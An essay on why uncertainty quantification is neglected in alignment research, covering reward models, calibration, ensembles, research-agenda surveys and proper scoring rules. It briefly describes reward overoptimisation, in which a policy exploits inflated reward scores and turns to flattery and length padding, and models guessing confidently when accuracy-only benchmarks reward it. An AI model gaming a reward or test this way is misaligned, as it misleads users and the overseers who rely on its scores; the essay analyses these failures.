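# Why uncertainty quantification receives little attention in alignment research

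## What uncertainty quantification is and where alignment research could use it

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how likely a model's output is to be wrong, or how far the true value may be from it. A weather service does this when it forecasts a 30% chance of rain, as does an engineer who reports a length as 40 mm plus or minus 0.2 mm. In machine learning, the aim is to build systems that attach such estimates to their own outputs, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes as systems that can "know what they don't know". Machine-learning researchers study this problem widely, but most alignment researchers do not, even though several of their proposals depend on a solution.

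### Alignment research and reward models

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. One obstacle is that nobody can write those intentions down as a formula for a computer to maximise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids the need for a formula by learning from comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and train another model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Third, the language model, now called the policy, generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows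 a model's initial training on internet text. For mathematics and similar tasks, where a program can check the answer, developers also train the model to produce answers that pass the check.

A reward model's output is a single number. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, sets out the usual arithmetic. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then the predicted probability that a person prefers $y$ to a rival answer $y'$ is

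$$p(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being the preferred answer and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

That procedure doesn't attach a margin of error to the score. When two answers get equal scores, people may be evenly split between them, or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data, and the scores don't distinguish these cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) lists this as a basic defect of reward models. The policy is trained against the score regardless, and if training goes on long enough, it finds answers whose scores are too high. This leads to overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising while true quality falls. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and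 colleagues, 2026) mentions flattery of the user and answers padded for length among the symptoms of overoptimisation.

### Ignorance and chance

The literature distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing predicted and remains even with more data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English. The model's uncertainty about a language with few written texts is epistemic, while an ambiguous phrase leaves aleatoric uncertainty in any language.

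Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time, and someone trains ten networks on a long record of its flips, each to bet on the next one. All ten bet on heads, which is the better bet. Measuring uncertainty by their disagreement therefore gives zero, although the next flip is about as unpredictable as a flip can be. Zero is the correct epistemic uncertainty, because the networks have learned everything there is to learn about which bet is better, but it doesn't include the coin's randomness.

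To recover the randomness, the networks have to output probabilities instead of bets. Uncertainty can then be measured as entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged forecast, and it equals the average entropy of the separate forecasts plus a remainder that comes from their disagreement. If ten networks all forecast heads at 0.51, the total is 0.9997 bits and the remainder is zero. Suppose instead that the networks have little data on a coin, and five forecast heads at 0.99 and five at 0.01. The average forecast is 0.5 and the total is 1 bit, almost the same as before. But each forecast has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits come from disagreement, and observing a few flips of the coin would remove most of it.

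The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the coin example suggests. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring more features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, for example by filming the coin with a fast camera as it leaves the thumb. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of the data a model ordinarily encounters reduces its epistemic uncertainty, but a single observation obtained another way eliminates it. Researchers also disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025) imagines evidence that has ruled out all but two models, each certain of the opposite outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the models, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain plausible. I think the ordinary definition still holds in these examples,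 provided that "more data" means data that bear on the question.

Many studies do not make this distinction. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which about 62% of existing work on uncertainty estimation measured only total uncertainty.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that four in five of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Rudner and Toner give the example of a program that reads retina scans. A doctor will treat a patient given a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one given a 30% chance, even though the program would class both as probably healthy. That difference is worth acting on only if the percentages match the real frequencies.

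To check calibration, one sorts forecasts into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin with the outcomes. These are invented figures for a model that answers 400 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 15 points |

The model is overconfident, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is largest where its confidence is highest. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, averages these gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Here it is 10.5 points.

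Confidence scores can have a low calibration error without being useful. The model got 288 of the 400 questions right, or 72%. If it had assigned 72% confidence to every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used those scores to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Five ways to produce an estimate

A Bayesian neural network starts from a probability distribution over its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of parameter settings that fit the data and lowers the rest, producing the posterior distribution. The network answers a question by averaging the predictions of all possible settings, weighted by their posterior probability, and the spread among those predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. Exact calculation is infeasible for modern networks, so researchers approximate it, but Rudner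 and Toner note that approximating removes the guarantee that the uncertainty is accurate. For reward models, researchers often apply this method only to the last layer or a small add-on module and leave the rest of the network fixed.

An ensemble is several models trained separately for one task, typically from different random starting points. Their average serves as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. The members should agree on inputs like the training data, which they were all fitted to, and disagree more on other inputs. They can also share a mistake, in which case their agreement makes a wrong prediction look reliable. *RewardUQ* calls ensembles the predominant approach for reward models, where many researchers save money by having the members share one language model and training only a small scoring head for each. Small ensembles give only a rough estimate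 of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues calculate that five members estimate the variance with a relative error of about 71%.

Dropout sampling, or Monte Carlo dropout, estimates uncertainty with a single model. It runs the same input through the network many times, switching off a random fraction of the neurons each time, and uses the variation among the outputs as the measure of uncertainty. Dropout is normally applied only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one neuron.

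Output calibration corrects a trained model's probabilities without changing the model. The standard version, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. If the better of two options has a raw score 3 higher than the other, its probability is 95% at $T=1$ and 82% at $T=2$, but the order of the options never changes. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the best fit on examples they kept out of training. The correction takes very little compute, but it carries no guarantee for inputs unlike those examples. Conformal prediction, a related method, produces ranges that contain the true value with a chosen frequency, such as 95%, but this guarantee also lapses once the incoming data change.

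Stated confidence is a method specific to language models. The user asks for a percentage along with the answer, or developers train the model to output "unsure" where it would otherwise guess. This works when a company sells access to a model but hides its internals. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most other corrections are unavailable in that situation. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and may be just as wrong. Another check that needs no internal access is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, though this requires extra runs.

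### What the estimate is about

All these methods need an object, and in alignment research there are at least three candidates.

Uncertainty quantification is most familiar when applied to a model's answers, but it has to separate variation in wording from variation in meaning. Rudner and Toner observe that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct replies to one question, so a model can spread its probability over many wordings without being uncertain about the fact.

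Researchers could also quantify uncertainty in the score that a reward model or other evaluator assigns to an answer. The uncertainty-aware reward models that *RewardUQ* tests output a range of plausible scores instead of a single score. If the ranges for two answers do not overlap, the preference counts as confident; if they do, either answer could rank higher. Even if a policy's answers to exam questions were perfectly calibrated, a developer could not use that calibration to estimate the error in the scores that trained the policy.

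Uncertainty quantification could also be applied to concepts represented inside a model. Suppose researchers find a direction in a network's internal activity that seems to track whether a statement is deceptive, and want to use it as a lie detector or a training signal. They might repeat the search on a dozen separately trained networks. The spread in the results would show how much the finding depends on the training run and the search method. It would not show how uncertain any one network is about a given statement, or where the concept stops making sense. The latter matters a good deal if training then pushes towards extreme cases of the concept. On a related problem, *URL* (Kirchhof and Mucsányi, 2023) tested whether eleven methods for estimating uncertainty in the internal representations of image models gave estimates that carried over to eight new datasets. Methods that addressed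 the representation itself, or predicted the model's loss directly, beat those that relied on class probabilities, but reliable transfer remained an open problem.

### Three uses

Human judgements are expensive, and uncertainty estimates can help a developer choose which ones to buy. Suppose a developer has 10,000 unlabelled pairs of answers and money to label 500. The developer scores every pair with an ensemble of reward models, then sends out for labelling the 500 pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. This approach, called active learning, needs epistemic uncertainty in particular, because where people are evenly split over a matter of taste, every model may correctly predict 50%, and another label would improve the models little.

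Uncertainty estimates can also correct the bias that comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. A reward model might score fifty ordinary answers of true quality 1 with a typical error of 0.5, and fifty strange answers of true quality 0 with a typical error of 2. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-scoring ordinary answer will score about 2.1 on average and the best-scoring strange one about 4.5. The strange answer wins because the scores for strange answers have larger errors. Subtracting the variance of the error from each score reverses the order, giving about 1.9 for the ordinary answer and 0.5 for the strange one.

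Lowering rewards in proportion to their uncertainty is called pessimism, and Hahami and colleagues derive how large the deduction should be. RLHF normally charges the policy for straying from its starting point, at a rate $\beta$. They imagine an adversary who may shift the believed distribution of rewards towards bad outcomes and who pays for the shift at the same rate, a choice they make for simplicity. For a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the worst the adversary can do is

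$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

so the deduction in the example corresponds to $\beta = 0.5$. For other distributions the formula is only approximate, and with a small $\beta$ it can push the reward below the lowest score that any member of the ensemble gave. The whole correction also presupposes that $\sigma^2$ tracks the reward model's real errors.

The remaining use is to flag out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in a model's training data. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then sent to Boston in winter, where it encounters snow. An evaluator trained on short chat answers faces a similar change when it has to score the log of an AI agent's two-hundred-step programming job. A single evaluator would return a score as usual, but if an ensemble of evaluators disagrees far more on the log than on chat answers,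 the system can withhold the score and pass the case to a person.

### Proposed explanations for the neglect

Uncertainty quantification may receive little attention because most benchmarks score only accuracy. A model that answers "I don't know" earns no more than one that guesses wrongly, so developers have little reason to improve its uncertainty estimates. Another possible reason is cost, since an ensemble multiplies the computing costs of models that are already expensive to train and run. Or researchers may be responding to the limited evidence that better estimates improve a trained system's behavior.

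## How much attention surveys and research agendas give it

All three explanations rest on the assumption that alignment researchers neglect uncertainty quantification. The most direct check would be to count the researchers, papers and grants devoted to it. Lists of research priorities are a cruder test, but they show whether the people who plan safety research include it among the field's needs.

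### A survey of 105 research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), used an unusually fine-grained list of 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, grouped into 20 categories. Specialists chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with two statements about each area in those categories. The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

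O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take their survey, starting with those who were first author on papers the team had picked as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded, rating about five areas each on average. Twenty-nine areas, including everything under fairness, ethics and privacy, received too few ratings to rank, leaving 76 ranked areas.

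Uncertainty quantification is on the list, under robustness. The entry covers ensembles, conformal prediction and Bayesian methods for estimating and calibrating a model's confidence. Four specialists rated it, and their answers averaged 3.75 on both questions, for a promise of 14.06. That makes it joint 35th of 76, level with defences against poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. These are its neighbours in the robustness category and a few areas from elsewhere in the ranking:

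| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models (robustness) | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| 35= | Uncertainty quantification (robustness) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 4 |
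| 35= | Defending against poisoning and backdoors (robustness) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 4 |
| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections (robustness) | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |
| 65 | Adversarial robustness to perturbations (robustness) | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 4 |
| 69 | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |

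The four specialists' average ratings were just below 4 ("agree") for both statements. Fifteen areas averaged at least 4 on both.

With so few raters, the exact rank means little. If one of the four had answered both questions one step higher, uncertainty quantification would have tied for 19th place, and one step lower would have put it 50th. The comparison within robustness is probably more reliable, because each of the five areas in that category had four raters, presumably the same people. They rated uncertainty quantification below the control of untrusted models but above defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests), so they didn't see it as generally less promising than better-known areas in the category.

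Summaries of rankings for funders tend to leave out areas ranked in the middle. In the web summary of its *Expert Survey*, IAPS advises anyone with less than $10 million and a two-year horizon to fund evaluations of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems, and work on measuring and monitoring multi-agent systems. The summary doesn't mention uncertainty quantification.

### A crowded field in machine learning

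Woodside and Hendrycks reached a rather different verdict in 2022, in a list of open problems posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. They chose problems that suit experimental machine learning and that researchers can work on without making models more capable in general. They rated each problem from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability, and a higher neglectedness rating meant that fewer people were working on the problem.

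| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |

They use "interpretable uncertainty" to mean calibration together with outputs that people can read, such as confidence intervals. They gave it the lowest possible rating for neglectedness because "many people are working on it". They guessed that about three times as many people (half an order of magnitude more) work on it as on anomaly detection.

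Woodside and Hendrycks's low rating for neglectedness covers all of machine learning, so it doesn't show that alignment researchers give uncertainty much attention. The wider literature is large enough that the survey by Huang and colleagues could cite a tally of what share of existing work separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Woodside and Hendrycks described current work as measuring how badly calibrated models are on typical inputs, on shifted data and under attack. They mentioned a model of human values that represents its own moral uncertainty, which is much closer to what alignment needs, only among their hopes for more advanced research. They also made exceptions to the low rating, calling calibration against adversaries "highly neglected", along with newer forms of output such as conditional forecasts (60% likely if another event happens, 25% if it doesn't).

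It is doubtful that alignment researchers stay away from uncertainty quantification only because people elsewhere are already working on it. Transparency, the effort to understand a model's inner workings, got the same rating for neglectedness as uncertainty and a lower one for tractability. Yet O'Brien and colleagues gave interpretability, explainability and transparency their own category with seven areas, while uncertainty got a single line. Transparency was rated higher for importance, so researchers may have thought it mattered more.

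Woodside and Hendrycks also recorded two criticisms of work on uncertainty, without necessarily endorsing them. One is that good estimates help the people who operate and inspect a model but don't directly reduce the hazards in the model itself. The other is that only work with a direct effect deserves support, and many of the benefits of uncertainty work are indirect or depend on human institutions. Both criticisms fit an estimate shown on an operator's screen, but they fit less well when the estimate lowers a reward during training, because it then changes which answers the policy learns to give.

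In a 2026 post, a doctoral student in Bayesian deep learning described the gap between that field and AI safety. The student was trying to make Bayesian methods computationally practical for large networks, motivated by the view that a safe system recognises when it may be wrong. In the AI safety literature, the student found a great deal about alignment, control, cybersecurity, deception and misuse, but almost nothing about uncertainty. This account illustrates the gap but doesn't prove it, because the student had been reading for a few weeks and had found some papers on calibration and conformal prediction, and the survey's taxonomy has an entry for the subject.

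The student observes in the post that most existing research examines whether a model can detect when its own answer is unreliable. *RewardUQ* and other work on uncertain reward models examine whether one kind of evaluator can detect when its verdict on a model is unreliable, so the student goes too far in reporting no direct work on this question. Research agendas give the two questions different amounts of attention.

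### Two agendas without an entry for it

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss a draft list of priorities for AI safety research. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them once they are running. It has no section on uncertainty quantification or calibration.

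Other sections touch on parts of the subject. In a passage on finding loopholes in the goals given to a system, Song and colleagues ask whether "active learning or goal ensembling techniques" could reduce ambiguity, but they don't pursue the question. Just before, they mention assistance games, a framework in which an AI system must work out what its user wants while remaining uncertain about it. They also list anomaly detectors as possible monitors. They give the fullest treatment to Scientist AI, a proposed guardrail that would estimate the probability that another system's action is unsafe and block the action if necessary.

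They also devote a section to metrology, the science of measurement. Tests of AI systems, they write, often lack precision and repeatability, and better tests would reduce uncertainty and the need for large safety margins. This concerns the evaluator's verdict, as the student wished. But they propose better tests and better methods of quantitative risk assessment, not automated evaluators that report how far to trust each of their own judgements.

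*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) goes through the stages of conventional risk management and identifies what remains unsolved at each one for the most advanced models. The part on safeguards around a deployed model lists model uncertainty as one of the things a monitor can watch, along with hardware activity, users, inputs and outputs, internal activity and written reasoning. It also briefly mentions uncertainty as something engineers can influence while a model runs. None of the three open problems at the end of this part is about how to estimate it. Unfamiliarity probably isn't the reason, because Tim Rudner, who wrote *Key Concepts in AI Safety* with Toner, is one of the paper's 29 authors.

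Uncertainty about risk gets much more space. One open problem is how to present risk estimates so that people can act on them without losing sight of the uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can give a false sense of precision. They also discuss the thresholds at which developers hold back a model or add safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin around such thresholds to allow for errors, such as a test that fails to draw out everything a model can do, but developers often leave the margin out.

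Setting that margin requires uncertainty quantification. Suppose a developer will not release a model that succeeds at a dangerous task more than 20% of the time, and the model succeeds in 15 of 100 trials. The standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 23%, so sampling error alone leaves it unclear whether the model exceeds the limit. The test may also have failed to elicit the model's full ability. Ziosi and colleagues assign the problem of presenting such uncertainty to developers' safety teams, specialists in risk modelling and measurement, and experts in fields such as biosecurity. Those are sensible choices, but a machine-learning researcher looking for a topic in uncertainty quantification would probably not recognise this problem as one.

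### Whether the work continues under other names

The agendas may cover uncertainty quantification more than they appear to, because safety researchers use other names for it, probably hallucination, honesty, abstention or anomaly detection. Work under these names can fairly be counted if it produces or needs an estimate of how likely an output is to be wrong.

Much of the research on hallucination counts as uncertainty quantification, because a program that flags probable fabrications is estimating the chance of error. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* has both terms in its title. Other research on hallucination aims to make errors rarer without estimating how likely they are. Song and colleagues give two examples: training models on suitable data, and designing systems that support their claims with references. Either could raise a model's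 accuracy from 80% to 90% and leave it as confident in its remaining wrong answers as in its right ones.

Abstention depends more clearly on uncertainty quantification, since a system that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong has to estimate when that is. The quality of the estimate limits the quality of the abstention. The hypothetical model in the section on calibration was right 80% of the time when it claimed 95% confidence. If it answered only those questions, a user would expect one error in twenty and get one in five. Refusing a dangerous request is different, because it needn't involve any doubt about the answer.

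Honesty is mostly a separate topic from uncertainty quantification. Woodside and Hendrycks define an honest model as one that outputs only what it believes to be true, and they deliberately separate this from calibration. In their view, truthfulness usually combines accuracy, calibration and honesty, and they wanted a target that researchers could pursue without also making models more accurate. Song and colleagues similarly define dishonesty as stating something the model believes to be false. By these definitions, the overconfident model above would be honest if it reported its 95% confidence. The two fields overlap when a model has good internal estimates but misreports them, because its stated confidence is then of little use.

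Anomaly detection is the strongest example of uncertainty quantification appearing under another name. Woodside and Hendrycks describe systems that flag unfamiliar inputs for human review or switch to a cautious fallback, and alignment proposals use out-of-distribution detection for the same purpose. They gave anomaly detection three dots for importance and interpretable uncertainty two, so a search of their list for "uncertainty" would miss the more highly rated of the two topics. Anomaly detection and uncertainty quantification overlap only partly, however. A translation program may translate a very unusual sentence correctly, and a detector that measures only how unusual the sentence is will raise a false alarm.

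Relabelling therefore explains a good part of the apparent gap in work on uncertainty about a model's answers. It explains much less of the gap for the scores that a reward model or another evaluator assigns, because work on hallucination, honesty and abstention concerns what a model tells its user and may never involve the reward model. The Singapore document comes closest to this problem in its phrase about goal ensembling and its sentence on assistance games. The evidence of neglect is strongest for uncertainty about evaluators' scores, although a small literature on uncertain reward models exists.

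### What such lists cannot measure

Whether a topic gets its own heading depends partly on how many headings there are. Song and colleagues have about two dozen sections and subsections at the level where uncertainty quantification might have appeared, while the IAPS survey has 105 areas. A list of the survey's top two dozen areas would also have left out an area ranked 35th.

The lists are not independent either. O'Brien and colleagues based their taxonomy mainly on a 2024 review of open challenges by Anwar and colleagues, and the Singapore planners used the same review. The planners also drew on an earlier paper by Hendrycks, a listed contributor to their document, and on the priorities of the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund. Stephen Casper coordinated the writing in Singapore and is an author of the risk-management paper. An omission in one list can easily be repeated in the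 next, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent lists would be.

A place in the middle of the survey's ranking doesn't show how much research an area receives, because the specialists judged what another $10 million would achieve. They might give a low answer because an area is hopeless or because it already has plenty of money. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to reverse-engineer the parts of a network, came 60th, although Woodside and Hendrycks already described transparency research as highly funded in 2022. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback came 69th, although Ziosi and colleagues count feedback from AI systems among the leading methods for fine-tuning frontier models.

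A subject with few listed open problems may still be important and far from finished. Ziosi and colleagues warn that where they found few problems, researchers may not yet have explored the area well enough to say what the problems are. A better measure of attention would count people and money, and sort papers by what they estimate, because a keyword search for "uncertainty" would miss some papers on hallucination detection and include papers on how to present risk forecasts to regulators.

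## What scoring rules reward in theory

One proposed explanation for the neglect of uncertainty quantification is that most benchmarks score only accuracy. It includes a mathematical claim, provable in a few lines, about which behavior scores highest.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess's expected score is therefore the probability that it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that some guess always does better on average than abstaining, assuming that there are finitely many plausible answers and that at least one is correct. The answers' probabilities of being correct must then add up to at least 1, so at least one must be above zero. Any answer with a probability above zero has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

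The advantage of guessing may be tiny. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right with any date, which is still more than zero. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also covers a model that searches the web. When the search leaves the answer uncertain, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

These advantages add up over a whole benchmark. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 four-option questions and have no idea about the other 30. The model that says "I don't know" 30 times scores 70. The model that guesses at random on those 30 scores 77.5 and makes 22.5 false claims on average, and it ranks higher on any leaderboard sorted by accuracy.

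A model scored on accuracy needs uncertainty estimates only to rank the candidate answers and choose the most probable one. It should give the same answer whether its top two candidates have probabilities of 30% and 25% or 90% and 5%, so getting the percentages right or reporting them doesn't improve its score.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Now suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the model's best answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average and abstaining still earns zero. Answering is therefore better when $p$ is greater than $(1-p)L$, which rearranges to

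$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of $L = 3$ points for a wrong answer, the threshold $t$ is 75%. At 60% confidence, the expected score from guessing is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so the model should abstain. At 80%, it is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points, so the model should answer. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess.

Kalai and colleagues first choose a threshold $t$, then set the penalty for an error to $t/(1-t)$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (Their preprint lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Partial credit for abstaining sets a threshold equally well. A test that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and nothing for an error also has a threshold of 75%.

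Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised errors, but a small penalty does little to discourage guessing. On a five-option test that deducts a quarter of a point per error, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 20%, the success rate of a blind guess. Anyone who can rule out even one option therefore still gains on average by guessing.

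Overconfidence lowers a model's score more when the penalty for errors is larger. The hypothetical model in the section on calibration reported 95% confidence in 200 answers and got 160 of them right. If each error lost it 9 points, it would answer all 200 questions, gain 160 points and lose 360. If it had correctly estimated its chance of being right at 80%, it would have abstained and scored zero. Under accuracy scoring, the overconfident model would have scored 160 on those questions, the same as a calibrated model that guessed.

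Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions. If the penalty for wrong answers is secret, cautious models do better when it is high and models that guess more do better when it is low, so no model is best in general unless it is always right. If the threshold is stated, a model can do as well as possible at every threshold by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. They call this behavioral calibration, and an auditor can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. Testing at only one threshold reveals little, since a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure will both answer when $t$ is 75%.

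### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A test can get more information by asking for the probability itself and scoring that. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is 0.6, a forecaster who reports 0.6 has an expected score of

$$0.6 \times (1-0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-0.6)^2 = 0.24$$

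A forecaster who reports 1 pays nothing when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.40. In general, if the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the randomness of the event, and no report can reduce it. The term $(q-p)^2$ is the extra penalty for reporting $q$ when the true probability is $p$, and it is zero only when $q = p$.

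A scoring rule is proper if no report does better in expectation than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse, as with the Brier score. A rule that penalizes the absolute difference between report and outcome, without squaring it, is not proper. If the true probability is 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1, so the best strategy is to exaggerate.

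The Brier score also fixes a weakness of calibration error: a model can get a calibration error of zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The overconfident model in the calibration table has an average Brier score of 0.207. Giving its average accuracy of 72% for every answer would improve the score slightly, to 0.202, by removing the overconfidence. Giving the actual share correct in each group (58%, 70% and 80%) would improve it further, to 0.193.

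Language models already train on a strictly proper scoring rule during their initial training on text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Kalai and colleagues argue that this tends to produce calibrated models, because if a model systematically gave too much probability to the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss. They reprint a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at this stage, and note that later reinforcement learning may make models less calibrated.

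A model with a calibrated distribution over texts can still make false statements. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, it represents its ignorance correctly, but when it generates a sentence it names one date, which is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. To reward an admission of ignorance, a developer has to score the model's statements as well as its probabilities over text.

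### Single predictions hide what a model doesn't know

Even a strictly proper rule cannot distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty if it scores one prediction at a time. For example, a forecaster might be given two coins, one known to be fair and the other drawn at random from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. The right forecast for a single toss of either coin is 50% heads, but the uncertainty is all aleatoric for the fair coin and all epistemic for the coin from the bag. Scoring that one forecast cannot separate the two cases, because the forecasts and the chances of each outcome are the same.

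The difference appears in a joint prediction, which assigns a probability to several outcomes together. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1/1024 with the fair coin and 1/2 with the coin from the bag. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a coin that has a two-thirds chance of heads on each toss and another that has a two-thirds chance of always landing heads.

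Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of coins that always land heads and coins that always land tails, and one coin is drawn and tossed ten times. A logarithmic score on the joint prediction separates a forecaster who knows what the bag contains from one who treats the coin as fair. The first loses 1 bit over the ten tosses, for the initial uncertainty about which kind of coin it is, while the second loses 10 bits. If both had to forecast each toss separately without seeing any results, both would lose 10 bits.

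Scoring the tosses one by one does expose the difference if the forecaster sees each result before predicting the next. A forecaster who understands the bag and sees the first toss land heads will forecast 100% heads for the second. Wen and colleagues prove more generally that a model learning from a stream of data must retain nearly all the information its past data contain about future outcomes taken together if each single prediction is to be nearly ideal. A benchmark that tests a fixed model on unrelated questions doesn't provide this feedback between predictions.

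### Why decisions depend on joint predictions

Choosing several things at once can require joint predictions. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two films to a user who is equally likely to be one of two types, and it wants the user to enjoy at least one. These are the chances of enjoying each film:

| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 100% | 0% | 73% | 50% |
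| Type B | 0% | 100% | 50% | 73% |
| Unknown type | 50% | 50% | 62% | 62% |

Films 3 and 4 are the best choices when judged individually, but either type of user has about a 13% chance of disliking both. Films 1 and 2 look worse individually, but the user is almost certain to enjoy at least one of them. This can't be worked out from the bottom row alone.

Joint predictions also matter when one decision produces information for later ones. Wen and colleagues consider a set of options in which all but one have a 50% chance of paying a point each round. The remaining option either always pays or never does, with equal chances. With ten options and 100 rounds, the best plan is to try the all-or-nothing option first and stay with it if it pays. This earns about 75 points on average, compared with 50 from using only the other nine. Perfect single predictions give all ten options the same 50% chance,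 so they provide no reason to try the informative option first.

Wen and colleagues also show that good joint predictions are sufficient in problems of this kind. Their method simulates future outcomes from the model's joint prediction, infers from them how often each option might pay, and picks the option that looks best. Regret is the number of points lost compared with always choosing the best option. For $K$ options and $T$ rounds, they prove a limit on it, which works out to an average loss per round of at most

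$$\sqrt{2\epsilon} + \frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln K}{2T}}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures the error of the joint prediction and $\tau$ is how many future outcomes per option it covers. The last term fades away as the rounds go on. The other two don't, but they shrink as the predictions become more accurate and cover more outcomes. The guarantee is loose. With ten options, reducing the $\tau$ term to 0.1 points a round takes joint predictions of 5,000 outcomes per option.

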